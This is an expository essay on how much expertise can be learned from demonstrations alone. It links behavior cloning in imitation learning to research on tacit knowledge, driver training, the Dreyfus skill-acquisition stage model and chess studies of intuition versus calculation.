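# Human Skill Acquisition and the Limits of Learning Expertise from Demonstrations

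## What it means to learn expertise from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a task from examples of someone performing it. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars since the late 1980s, and later to helicopters, robot arms and game programs. Training a language model on human text has the same mathematical form. The most widely used version is behavior cloning, which trains the machine to predict the action an expert took in each recorded situation. Much of the appeal is practical. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) observe in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that showing a robot how to grasp an object is simple, while designing a numerical score that produces good grasping can be hard.

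People also learn from demonstrations, but seldom from demonstrations alone. An apprentice watches the master, tries the job, hears what went wrong, and sometimes learns why the master does it that way. In behavior cloning, a model learns only from the expert's demonstrations. Psychologists and philosophers have spent decades studying how much of an expert's skill people can learn just by watching, and the same question applies to machines.

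### Four routes to a skill

Demonstration is showing someone performing a task, live or in a recording, without correcting the learner. Practice is the learner's own attempts, whose results the learner can perceive. Feedback is information about how good an attempt was, or what the learner should have done instead. Explanation is a statement of the reasons, cues or principles behind an action. Real teaching combines all four. Learning to drive, for example, involves each of them, and an instructor may give feedback and an explanation in the same sentence.

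Most learner drivers have watched other people drive for years before they first hold the wheel. From the back seat, a child learns that cars stop at red lights and that drivers look over their shoulder before pulling out. The systematic review *Use of Observational Learning to Promote Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* covers 14 studies that compared students who watched a model with students who did not. In 11 of them, watching improved motor skill. These results support including a model in physical education, but they don't show how far a student would get by watching alone.

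A driver learns the feel of how far the car swings for a given turn of the wheel, and how long it takes to stop, by acting and perceiving the result, which a passenger in the back seat cannot do. Tagliabue, Gianfranchi and Sarlo (2017), in *A First Step toward the Understanding of Implicit Learning of Hazard Anticipation*, had 16 inexperienced road users ride the same courses on a moped simulator twice, a week apart, with 39 hazard scenes in all. In the second session the riders had fewer accidents, and their skin conductance response, a small electrical change in the skin that accompanies alarm, came earlier. Because the scenes repeated and no comparison group merely watched them, some of the gain may be memory for those particular scenes. In an earlier experiment that the three researchers cite, people riding the simulator showed the skin response to a larger share of the hazards than people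 who watched the same scenes and pressed a key when they spotted danger. The skin response measures arousal, however, so this result does not establish a difference in skill.

Learners can also miss their own mistakes during practice. A learner who passes too close to a cyclist usually gets away with it, and thinks the drive went well until an instructor or an in-car alarm flags the error. *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents*, a review of training tools, describes an experiment in which one group of teenagers got immediate alerts about risky driving from an in-car monitor, while a second group also got weekly reports and their families could see their scores. The combination worked better than alerts alone. The reports may have added some information, but the more likely reason is that the teenagers' families now knew how they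 were driving.

Explanation can spare the learner the near miss. A parent who says "A child could step out between those vans" points out a cue and the reason to watch it. Parents rarely talk like this. *HazAPP* (O'Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings of supervised drives in which parents mostly talked about vehicle handling and navigation, and such talk seemed to follow driving errors rather than precede them. The paper is a protocol, with no results yet, for a randomized trial of a web course that teaches parents to discuss hazards before they become critical. The trial has 103 pairs of parents and teenagers. Talking can also interfere with hazard perception, however. *Commentary driver training* (Young, Crundall and Chapman) notes improvements after video-based training in spoken commentary, but says that producing a commentary live can make hazard perception worse.

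New drivers' crash records suggest that they still have much to learn after the supervised period. Teenagers rarely crash while a parent sits beside them. Their crash rate jumps as soon as they drive alone, then drops by 40% after 18 months of driving. O'Neal and colleagues take this drop as a sign that novices learn to anticipate hazards on the road, though other things also change in 18 months, including age. The low crash rate under supervision is also a poor measure of the learner's own skill because, as *Learning to Drive Safely* points out, the supervising adult is co-driving and controls much of the situation. The same article holds that the amount of practice matters less than how deliberate it is. This weakens the case for simply counting supervised hours, one of the options on which the British government sought views in the Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning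 period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)*.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Demonstrations matter more when experts cannot say what they do. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that this is often the case. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in acting but has not put, or cannot put, into words. The standard example, from Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), is a cyclist who can ride with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how a bicycle stays upright.

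Polanyi also explained why this happens. A skilled performer attends to the whole, such as staying upright or hitting the ball, and relies on the particulars that make it up. Shifting attention to the particulars hurts the performance, as when a batter looks at the bat and misses the ball. The performer therefore knows the particulars only through what they contribute to the whole and cannot report them one by one. Recognition works the same way. People pick out a familiar face at a glance, yet the British police of Polanyi's day used a file of 550 facial features to assemble a likeness from a witness's memory, and even then the likeness was only one clue among others.

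To change lanes, a driver turns the wheel towards the new lane and then back past the center to bring the car parallel with the road again. Drivers do this every day, but Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, describes simulator experiments in which drivers who lost sight of the road made the first turn and left out the second, so the car ran off the road. With feedback at the end of each trial, they learned after several trials to change lanes without seeing the road. In Xu's experiments with a real car, drivers changed lanes accurately without sight, but the error returned in the simulator, even one on a moving platform. Xu concluded that the forces a driver feels as the car moves are crucial. So the drivers already knew how to make the second turn, but they relied on a bodily cue that few of them could have named.

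When experts "cannot tell" what they know, a teacher should care whether nobody has put the knowledge into words yet or whether it might resist words however long anyone studied it. The second turn of the lane change was the first kind until researchers measured steering angles, and now we can describe it in a sentence. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which the cyclist knew how to perform before anyone found out what they were. But he thought that some knowledge of the second kind remains in all teaching, because instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and through that effort the pupil discovers something the teacher was unable to say. He also cites an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, and he calls such knowledge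 "unspecifiable in a stronger sense." Even there, only the performers were unable to specify the twitch. The experimenters could, because they had amplified the muscle's electrical signal a million times.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that some expertise cannot, even in principle, be captured in if-then rules, because its variables depend on one another. When a master butcher carves an ox, the right wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke and therefore on the previous wrist angle. Cheng's evidence is the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules, and that succeeded only in narrow domains. Their failure outside those domains is decent evidence that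 interviews miss a lot, but weaker evidence that no description could succeed, since engineers routinely use equations to describe mutually dependent quantities. Cheng also reports the opposing view of the sociologist Harry Collins, who holds that physics can in principle explain cycling in full and that people are merely too slow to use the explanation while riding.

The dispute matters less for imitation than it seems to, because what a recording contains doesn't depend on what an expert can describe. A log of steering angles fully records the second turn of the wheel in a lane change, whether or not the driver could describe it. By contrast, an experienced driver can often easily say that a child might run out from behind a van, but on the many days when no child appears, this hazard anticipation may show up in the log only as a slight easing of the accelerator, or not at all. *Effects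 of Cognitive, Simulator, and Real-World Training on Novice Driver Gaze Behaviour* lists poor visual search, along with poor hazard anticipation, among the reasons novices crash more often. A log of wheel and pedal movements does not show where a driver looks unless someone adds an eye tracker.

### Behavior cloning, step by step

The method begins with a recording of an expert controlling a machine. The expert is typically a person using a keyboard or joystick, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that it may also be a hand-written control program or another trained machine. At each time step, the recorder stores the situation (for a car, perhaps a camera image and the current speed) paired with the expert's action (the steering angle and pedal positions). The sequence of pairs from the start of a drive to its end is a trajectory.

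The designer then chooses a set of candidate policies. A policy is a rule, learned or written, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. In behavior cloning it usually takes the form of a probability for every possible action, and the candidates are usually all the settings of the weights in a neural network. Training searches for the candidate that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. In slightly simpler notation than Foster and colleagues use, the result of the search is

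$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln \pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

There are $n$ recorded trajectories, indexed by $i$, and each has $T$ steps, indexed by $t$. At step $t$ of trajectory $i$, the expert was in situation $s_{i,t}$ and took action $a_{i,t}$. The probability of that action in that situation under the candidate policy $\pi$ is $\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$. The natural logarithm, $\ln$, is negative for any probability below 1, and the minus sign makes it positive. The cloned policy, $\hat{\pi}$, is the one with the smallest total ("arg min") in the set of all candidates, $\Pi$.

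The quantity inside the sums is the loss for one step. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.01 about 4.6, so a policy is penalized heavily when it gives a very low probability to something the expert did. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, a probability density replaces the probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the cloned policy is also the one under which the expert's whole record of choices is most likely. The same formula applies to a language model, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

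The expert does not have to be good. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert policy is arbitrary and need not be optimal. If the recorded driver never signals, a clone that never signals fits the data perfectly.

### What the record leaves out

Every situation in the sum came from the expert's driving. The clone starts driving only after training, so the results of its own actions never enter the formula. Small mistakes can then lead it into situations the expert never showed, and so to larger mistakes, which researchers call compounding error. A trajectory does show what followed the expert's actions, but the formula uses each new situation only as input for predicting the next action, not to evaluate the previous one.

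*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the example of a program that learns to make bookings on websites. The expert data pair each situation with the expert's action, and all come from successful bookings. The paper's method adds records of a situation, an alternative action the program proposed, and what followed, such as an error message. Behavior cloning, which trains only on the expert pairs, uses no record of what followed an action.

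Those triples don't include a score. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, adds one, and actions that lead to higher scores become more likely. A machine that only copies can match an expert's braking without any information about whether the braking mattered, but one that learns from results can find out that it did. It may even find a better way than the expert's, though it has to make mistakes first, which is dangerous in a car. Online imitation learning is a compromise in which the machine drives and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the machine gets into. This is close to what a driving instructor does, and in the terms above it is feedback on practice, not demonstration.

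Demonstrations also leave out the demonstrator's reasons. A driver who brakes for a ball rolling into the road and a driver who brakes for a speed camera just beyond it may produce the same log entry, even though the lesson for the next street is different. Even an image showing both the ball and the speed camera doesn't show which one the driver was responding to. *Early Experience* tries to supply the missing reasons by having the model explain why the expert's action was preferable, but these explanations are the model's guesses.

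The log also doesn't contain the actions the demonstrator rejected. The loss depends only on the probability of the action the expert took, so two policies that each give that action 90% get the same score, even if one puts the remaining 10% on waiting two seconds longer and the other puts it on overtaking into oncoming traffic. When an action is missing from the log, nobody can tell whether the driver judged it dangerous, thought it just as good or never thought of it.

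### The question, and what could answer it

Which parts of expertise can a learner recover from records of situations and actions, and which must be learned another way? The lane change and the child behind the van suggest that much depends on what the records capture, but two driving examples are limited evidence.

First-person reports are the most direct evidence of what expertise is like for the expert. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus drew on them for their stage model, which treats skill as a sequence of qualitatively different ways of seeing and acting. But experts know more than they can tell, as Polanyi pointed out, so it helps that other researchers have compared the model with how chess players, nurses and decision-makers perform. Fieldworkers who follow a skill from one practitioner to the next see all four routes operating together, as they do in real life, which makes it hard to tell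 how much each contributes. Experiments can separate the routes by having one group watch while another practices, but they usually involve simple tasks and short periods. Studies that compare what experts say with what they do give some measure of how much their explanations omit.

A theorem can bound how far a machine that imitates an expert will fall short of that expert under stated assumptions, though a particular robot may not meet them. Experiments with robots and game programs have an advantage over studies of people because the engineer can know all the data the learner received. Nobody knows everything a teenager learning to drive picked up as a child in the back seat. Language models are trained on text in which a great many experts explain their reasons, so they offer a test of whether enough recorded explanation can replace practice and correction.

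## First-person reports and the Dreyfus stage model

In the late 1970s the US Air Force funded the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, both at the University of California, Berkeley, to study how pilots acquire skill. They concluded that beginners act on abstract rules, while skilled performers rely on concrete cases they have experienced. This reversed the view, which they associated with the psychologist Jean Piaget, that ability grows from the concrete to the abstract. The first full version of their stage model appeared in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a short report for the Air Force.

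### Where the descriptions came from

The Dreyfus brothers ran no experiment for the report. They took performers' descriptions of how a task looked to them as they improved, and put these in order. The most detailed came from David Sudnow, a trained ethnographer who had written a book about how patterns of sound changed for him as he learned to improvise jazz at the piano. The brothers also drew on the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's research into how beginners and experienced chess players perceive the board. They used pilot interviews and instruction manuals for flying, but do not say how many pilots they interviewed or what they asked.

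The report also describes a student of a foreign language, who at first produces meaningless noises, then phrases, then whole sentences. Dreyfus and Dreyfus adapted this account from Sudnow's description of jazz, rather than from a language student's report. They chose language because they expected more readers to know what learning one is like. The similarity between the two examples is therefore not additional evidence for the model.

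They expected readers to prefer controlled experiments, and replied that laboratories remove the everyday familiarity on which skill depends. One of their examples is Konečni and Ebbesen's study of judges. In the laboratory, judges setting bail and passing sentence followed published guidelines. In court, where the researchers observed them unobtrusively, the same judges relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. This is good evidence that laboratory studies can mislead researchers about real work. But the researchers learned what the judges did in court by watching them rather than asking them, so the study supports field observation more than first-person reports.

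A year later, Stuart Dreyfus was more candid about the method in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding* (Dreyfus, 1981), a paper on business managers. He relied on people's memories of how a task had looked to them as novices and how that changed, and he ranked these memories above careful observation of learners at work. He thought people could report whether they were calculating or simply acting, and whether it was slow or tiring, but were unreliable about which facts and rules they had learned. He asked readers to check the stages against their own experience and to accept his conclusions only if the descriptions seemed right. He admitted that his example of a marketing manager at each stage was speculation, because he had no experience of marketing.

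### Four functions that change one at a time

The 1980 report organizes the stages around four mental functions, each with an early and a later form. Each stage after the first changes one function from its early form to its later one.

| Function | Early form | Later form | Changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational: the learner picks out features that need no experience to recognize | Situational: the learner recognizes patterns from past cases | Competence |
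| Recognition | Decomposed: the learner sees separate elements | Holistic: the learner sees a whole situation in which some elements matter more | Proficiency |
| Decision | Analytical: the learner works out the action from a principle | Intuitive: the action comes with the situation | Expertise |
| Awareness | Monitoring: the learner keeps watch on the performance | Absorbed: the monitoring stops | Mastery |

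A novice pilot, whose four functions are all in their early form, follows rules to move the controls based on the instruments and the tilt of the horizon. A competent pilot can also recognize when the plane is too high on its approach, a pattern that an instructor has to teach by pointing out examples. A proficient pilot who is intent on landing sees the plane's position and its angle to the runway as important and ignores the terrain beyond the far end. If the approach goes badly enough, the pilot may consider breaking off and going around again, and that terrain then becomes crucial. An expert no longer needs a principle to connect a situation to an action. Pilots reported that at this stage they stopped being aware of flying an airplane and felt that they were simply flying. In moments of mastery, the expert puts the effort once used for monitoring into the performance.

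The model's four functions, with two forms each, could combine in 16 ways, but the model allows only five because Dreyfus and Dreyfus hold that each change requires the ones before it. If they are right, nobody decides intuitively while still seeing a situation as separate elements. They warned trainers that, because of this order, an aid that improves performance at one stage may keep the student from reaching the next. They gave examples of the order but did not look for exceptions to it.

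The stages kept changing. *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979), an earlier paper for the Air Force, described only three kinds of performance. The 1981 paper has five stages, like the 1980 version, but it drops mastery and adds an "advanced beginner" after the novice. The advanced beginner does roughly what the competent performer did in 1980, and competence now means acting on a consciously chosen plan. Mastery later returned as a sixth stage, with a new meaning. The descriptions may still be accurate, but the number of stages depended on how the brothers chose to divide the learning process.

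### A driver from the first lesson onward

Two later works give the fullest account. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) summarizes a chapter of the brothers' 1986 book, *Mind over Machine*. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) adds mastery as a stage and describes in more detail how people move between stages. Both use driving as an example.

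A novice learning to drive a car with a manual gearbox reads the speedometer and follows a rule, such as shifting into second gear when the needle points to 10. Instruction starts with the speedometer because anyone can read it without having driven. The learner adjusts their driving to match the rule, using the instructor's feedback or their own checking. The rule soon fails, because a car that is climbing a hill or carrying a heavy load stalls if the driver shifts too early. Rousse and Dreyfus point out that even a novice already understands some things, since no instructor has to explain that the things in the mirror are behind the car.

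After some time on real roads, the learner becomes an advanced beginner, who can hear when an engine is racing or straining. Dreyfus argues that no list of features captures these sounds, so the learner has to hear examples. Another cue is the tilted head of a nearby driver looking at a phone. The learner can now follow a maxim, which is advice that makes sense only to someone with experience, such as to shift up when the engine sounds as if it is racing and down when it sounds as if it is straining. As cues, rules and maxims accumulate, the learner has no way to tell which matter most, and driving becomes exhausting.

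A competent driver copes with the overload by choosing a plan or perspective, which determines what to attend to and what to ignore. When leaving the freeway on a curved off-ramp, the driver pays attention to speed, not to whether to shift gears. After considering the speed, the road surface and the urgency of the trip, the driver may conclude that the car is going too fast. The driver then decides whether to ease off the accelerator, release it completely or brake. The driver feels relieved after getting through the curve, or shaken if the car starts to skid.

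A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain feels through the seat, without reasoning, that the car is going too fast. Rousse and Dreyfus call this an intuitive perspective, an immediate sense of what matters in a situation. The driver still has to decide what to do about the speed, and loses some time doing so. According to the model, seeing becomes intuitive before acting does because there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of reacting to it. A driver therefore gains enough experience with the ways of seeing sooner than with the ways of reacting.

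An expert driver's foot simply comes off the accelerator and presses the brake as hard as the curve requires. Through further experience, the driver has learned to distinguish situations that once all looked like "too fast for this curve" but call for different reactions, and each now triggers its own response.

Neither work gives an example of a master driver. Rousse and Dreyfus reserve mastery for highly motivated experts who, mostly during practice, set aside the perspective that comes to them and try another, even though they may perform worse for a while. Their examples include Dick Fosbury, who saw that deep foam mats would let a high jumper land on his back, and changed the sport by jumping that way. In their account, the total absorption that defined mastery in 1980 is now only a passing state that experts sometimes enter.

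### Choosing without a rule

The step from competence to proficiency matters most to the model because it is where reasoning starts to give way to intuition. Dreyfus writes that competent performers would like a rule for choosing a perspective, but there are more kinds of situation than anyone can name, so no teacher can list the right plan for each. Learners have to choose without being sure, and then see what happens. This makes them care about the result in a new way, because a competent driver who skids has to blame their own choice and can't blame a rule, as a beginner can when the car stalls.

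In Dreyfus's chess example, a competent player decides that the opponent's king is poorly defended and attacks it. The pieces around that king now stand out, and the player ignores weaknesses and losses elsewhere. If the attack is mistimed, the player has taken those losses for nothing and will probably lose the game. Dreyfus holds that the resulting elation or remorse strengthens perspectives that worked and inhibits those that failed, so that in a similar position the better one occurs to the player unprompted. He recommends mentally replaying a performance move by move to let it sink in, not to analyze it. Rousse and Dreyfus describe a cook who plans to finish the hot dish first and then has to serve it cold. Next time, the low burner that could have kept the dish warm will stand out to the cook.

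Dreyfus says that proficiency seems to develop "if, and only if," people take in experience in this involved way. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that those who resisted involvement stagnated. But causation could also run the other way, since nurses who are improving may come to care more about their work. To support "only if," researchers would have to find detached learners who put in as many hours and still fell short. Emotion was also a late addition to the account. In 1980 the brothers attributed progress to experience with concrete cases and did not mention emotion. In 1981 Stuart Dreyfus wrote only that performers try various plans, observe the results and unconsciously develop a sense of which plan suits which situation.

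A learner who suffers over a bad choice also finds out that it was bad, and the descriptions do not separate the feeling from the information. In *System 0* (Dreyfus, 2014), a chapter on intuition, Stuart Dreyfus connected the two by treating emotion as the brain's reward signal, which registers how well an action went. He compared this with reinforcement learning and wrote that emotion is essential for acquiring and refining a skill but plays no part in performing it. On this reading, the learner needs practice with feedback on its quality, and fear and elation are how people happen to get some of that feedback.

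### Imitation, and other people's cases

Dreyfus and Dreyfus begin the 1980 report by saying that a person can learn a skill as a baby does, by imitation and "floundering" trial and error, or from an instructor or a manual. They call instruction far more efficient and, for something as dangerous as flying, essential. The rest of the report covers only instruction, which is why its title refers to "directed" skill acquisition, so the model has no separate stages for people who learn by watching. The model may also describe novices as following rules partly because they were taught that way, since people who receive rules first will naturally remember starting with them.

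Rousse and Dreyfus later made some allowance for learners who don't start by mastering the rules. They note that some talented musicians begin by tinkering with an instrument and mimicking other players, and learn the rules afterward. Someone learning Photoshop may skim the manual, try things out, and return to the manual when stuck, by which time its rules are easier to grasp. Rousse and Dreyfus describe such learners as starting in a mixture of the first two stages, and say that nobody can jump straight from novice to competence.

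The model's experts also draw on other people's cases. In 1980 the brothers wrote that a chess expert's sense of the right move comes from positions met in play or from the "involved study" of positions. In 1981 Dreyfus described an expert marketing manager who recognizes a situation from having watched competitors go through it. If he is right, some of an expert's intuition comes from the results of other people's choices, which is hard to reconcile with the later emphasis on making one's own choices and feeling the results. The word "involved" may resolve the conflict. A student who covers up the next move in a published game, commits to a plan and then looks at what the master played is practicing and getting feedback, while one who merely plays through the moves has only a demonstration. The brothers did not say which kind of study they meant.

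### When experts stop to think

The best-known sentence in *Mind over Machine* says that when things are proceeding normally, experts do not solve problems or make decisions but do "what normally works." The psychologist Fernand Gobet objected that chess experts do search through possible moves. *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (Dreyfus and Rousse, 2018) points out that the sentence is limited to normal conditions and that the book has a whole section on how experts deliberate.

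Rousse and Dreyfus describe two ways that experts deliberate. Experts use calculative deliberation when a situation is so strange that no perspective occurs to them, and they fall back on rules and maxims as a less skilled performer would. For example, an American driving in England has to keep remembering which side of the road to use, because the practiced response is now dangerous. In "perspectival deliberation," the expert already has an intuitive perspective and uses reflection to test or improve it.

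Sometimes an expert sees two perspectives and has to choose between them. A chess player can imagine the positions each would lead to and judge them by intuition, perhaps after asking a coach. At other times the expert sees only one perspective but feels uneasy about a detail at its edge. The expert can then concentrate on that detail until it either seems unimportant again or becomes the center of a new perspective. A chess player may discover the opponent's perspective this way, in time to avoid a blunder. In his 1981 paper, Dreyfus had already given executives similar advice, which was to look hard at the issues they find themselves dismissing and to ask trusted experts what they consider important.

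One example comes from the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in August 1949. Flames 30 feet high were 200 yards behind a crew of firefighters, and their foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading them uphill through tall grass toward a ridge. Dodge suddenly told them to drop their tools. He then set fire to the grass and ordered everyone to lie down where it had burned. The crew thought he had gone mad. He survived in the ashes, and thirteen of the others died. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that Dodge had been treating the grass only as something to push through, but that it kept bothering him, and that he saw the situation differently once he paid attention to it. This is their reconstruction from later accounts of the fire, and Dodge could have arrived at the idea in some other way.

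The two kinds of deliberation make the model more believable but harder to test. An expert who acts without thinking fits the model, and so does one who thinks, provided the situation was novel or the thinking served an intuition. Rousse and Dreyfus tie novelty to whether a perspective occurs to the expert, so using the expert's hesitation as evidence of novelty would be circular. A fair test would need someone to rate how familiar each situation is before the expert sees it.

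### Why experts struggle to give their reasons

The Dreyfus brothers think that a beginner's rules disappear as skill develops. If the rules only became fast and automatic, a patient interviewer might still recover them. In 1979 the brothers gave the example of touch typists, who cannot remember which finger strikes the letter "b" although they once had to learn it. They added that performance improves dramatically once the rules are gone, and that a skilled performer who attends to the separate movements, like Polanyi's batter, can do worse than a beginner.

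Automatic rules could explain part of this. The 1980 report itself cites experiments by Shiffrin and Schneider, who found that people can carry out a sequence of mental operations quickly and without attention once they have repeated it often enough. A typist whose rules had become automatic might also be unable to state them. Speed alone wouldn't explain why an expert driver shifts correctly on a hill where the novice's rule stalls the car, but the expert might be using better rules without knowing it.

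The results of a reasoning puzzle that the brothers cite also fit two explanations. Twenty-four people had to choose which of four items to turn over to check an if-then rule. Seven chose correctly when the rule involved arbitrary symbols, and 22 did when it involved stamps on sealed letters. Stuart Dreyfus thought that concrete experience had taught people the answer directly. He acknowledged that it might instead have given them a logical understanding that they could not put into words.

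In Dreyfus's view, an expert may have no reason to give. A manager knows from experience that a response worked in similar situations, but not why. In 2014 Dreyfus went further and wrote that such skill "cannot, in principle, be explained," because it depends on connections between brain cells that all of a person's relevant experiences have shaped together. When questioned, experts may recall rules they learned as beginners or invent new ones, but he thought neither would explain what they do. He accepted, however, that they can report what stands out to them. An expert nurse who cannot justify a judgment may still be able to tell a student which change in the patient's color prompted it.

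His claim about what is possible in principle goes too far. The same chapter describes an outfielder who catches a fly ball by watching the angle at which he sees it and adjusting how he runs. That explains the skill at least partly, whether or not the outfielder could have explained it himself, much as the researchers' description explains the driver's lane change.

### What these reports can support

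Reports like these are good evidence of how skill feels, and they can help researchers decide what to look for. The pilots' sense that they were simply flying suggests that they no longer worked through the instruments in a fixed order. Dreyfus and Dreyfus cite Air Force research by De Maio and colleagues that fits this. Instructor pilots noticed abnormal readings faster and more accurately than students. The students appeared to check the instruments systematically, while the researchers could detect no pattern in how the instructors looked, though there may have been one.

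The brothers also ran a small test of intuitive expertise. They had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that he heard at about one per second. Dreyfus reports that Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. The result suggests that strong play is possible with little conscious calculation. But Kaplan was only one player, and he may still have been able to picture the next few moves to some extent while adding.

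Reports are much weaker evidence of what caused an improvement. A driver may remember both the fright of a skid and driving better afterward, but cannot tell from memory whether the fright, the information or another month on the road caused the improvement. Reports also don't show how common a path is. Sudnow learned to improvise and the pilots learned to fly, but the brothers did not look for people who stayed detached and became excellent, or who cared intensely and never improved. Asking readers to check the stages against their own memories does not solve this problem, because someone who has just read that competence is frightening may well remember it that way.

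Memory also cannot show that the stages are distinct. Adults looking back over years of driving may recall a few different ways it felt, even if the change from one to the next was gradual. The brothers' explanation of how skill develops suggests that the change is gradual. In the 1979 paper, a pilot starts with a single picture of a normal landing. With experience, it divides into separate pictures for a strong crosswind on a short runway, a strong crosswind on a long runway, and so on, until each picture calls for just one action. These divisions need not happen together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted that a pilot might handle one kind of emergency by rule and another by immediate recognition, and Rousse and Dreyfus now say that an expert can move among all five stages within one performance. To find out whether learners pass through distinct stages, researchers would have to follow the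 same people for years and see whether what they notice, how they decide and how they feel about it tend to change at the same time.

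## Chess, nursing and decision studies that test the stage model

Researchers can test two claims in the stage model. The first is that learners move through qualitatively different stages in a fixed order, and the second is that experts act without calculating when things are going normally. Evidence on the first claim is thin, and much of it comes from interviews with nurses. There is far better evidence on the second because chess players have ratings, play against a clock and make moves that a computer can grade.

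### Do learners pass through stages?

Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher, applied the Dreyfus stages to nursing. She and her colleagues interviewed nurses in groups, observed them closely at work and asked them at length about their personal histories. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, accept this work as some direct support for the model. The support is limited because sorting nurses' accounts into five stages produces five stages whether or not skill develops that way, and comparing junior nurses with senior ones can't show whether any one nurse improved in jumps or gradually.

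Gobet and Chassy, both psychologists and chess masters, think researchers have documented the stages poorly. They cite evidence, some of it Benner's own, that a person can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The Dreyfus brothers had conceded this. If a nurse can be an expert with one kind of patient and merely competent with another, then "stage" describes how someone handles a type of problem, not the person's overall progress. Gobet and Chassy say this undermines one of the model's main theoretical contributions. People may still go through the same sequence of stages for each type of problem, but nobody in this dispute offers evidence of that.

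They also object to the idea that skill moves from abstract rules to concrete cases. In physics the order seems to be reversed, since novices respond to a problem's surface features while experts see the underlying principle. Physics experts also solve routine problems within seconds, so speed does not require giving up abstraction.

Adolfo Peña raised a related doubt that the model might not explain how doctors learn, since solving clinical problems draws on both explicit and tacit knowledge. The psychologist Gary Klein, known for his research on firefighters, would abandon the model altogether. He argues that many fields have no tactical rules to give a novice, and that trainees who are given procedures often stay attached to them. The first point limits the model to subjects that people teach by rule, which is roughly what "directed skill acquisition" meant in 1980. The second is a bigger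 problem for anyone using the model to design training, because if trainees often get stuck on rules, starting them on rules may be part of the cause.

### Thinking aloud at the chessboard

Adriaan de Groot showed players a chess position and had them think aloud while they chose a move. World-class players turned to the promising moves much sooner than weaker experts did, but did not consider many more moves overall. De Groot wrote that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Both sides of the later argument could use these results, since the best players understood the position quickly and then searched.

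In 2018 Fernand Gobet accused the Dreyfus brothers of denying that experts search or think analytically, and of ignoring de Groot. Dreyfus and Rousse replied that *Mind over Machine* describes a chess master who senses an opportunity, follows a sequence of moves in imagination and judges the resulting positions by intuition. They also pointed to Stuart Dreyfus's 1982 journal paper on business managers, which discusses de Groot's work. In it Dreyfus argued that looking ahead is feasible in chess because an imagined position is as complete, and so as meaningful, as the one on the board. He warned against assuming that skilled people in other fields also look ahead. He also thought calculation could not be crucial to strong masters, since they still play at expert level with ten seconds a move.

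In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) quoted Dreyfus's 2004 claim that "normally an expert does not calculate" and does not even think. He also quoted the book, which says that an expert will deliberate when time permits and the outcome is crucial, but that this "does not require calculative problem solving." According to the book, conscious calculation returns an expert to the level of a novice or, at best, a competent performer. Gobet called these statements contradictory and found no explanation in the book of when experts calculate and when they don't. He added that every protocol in de Groot's standard experiment contains search. Two of the three positions might count as unusual, but the third was normal, and several players noticed that it resembled positions or openings they knew.

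The blanket charge fails because the book describes a master looking ahead, and "does not require" leaves room for it. The complaint about de Groot is half right. Dreyfus had discussed him in the 1982 paper, but the book left out evidence that bears directly on its main claim. Gobet's point about the normal position is the strongest in the exchange. A defender could fairly object that asking players for the best move and a running commentary invites deliberation, so de Groot's protocols don't show what players do when left alone. That objection doesn't apply to records of real games.

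Dreyfus's warning that chess is special also applies to his own evidence. If we can learn little about managers from chess players' calculations, we can learn just as little about them from the game that Julio Kaplan played while adding numbers. Gobet and Chassy also note that the account of Kaplan's games omits how much weaker the opponent was and whether Kaplan played worse than usual. They cite a controlled experiment by Robbins and colleagues in which players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied their conscious attention.

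### What happens when players get more time, or less

If experts choose by intuition, how long they have to think should make little difference to how well they play. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, review studies of extra thinking time and of time pressure, and add two of their own.

Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes to find the best move in a tactical position while thinking aloud. They had a computer grade both the first move each player mentioned and the one finally chosen. The stronger group had an average Elo rating of 2194. Elo is a scale calculated from game results on which beginners fall below 1000 and grandmasters above 2500. The weaker group averaged 1836. Both groups ended with better moves than they had started with, especially in difficult positions. How often they kept their first idea depended on the difficulty:

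| Players | Kept the first move, easy positions | Kept the first move, difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker | 50% | 25% |

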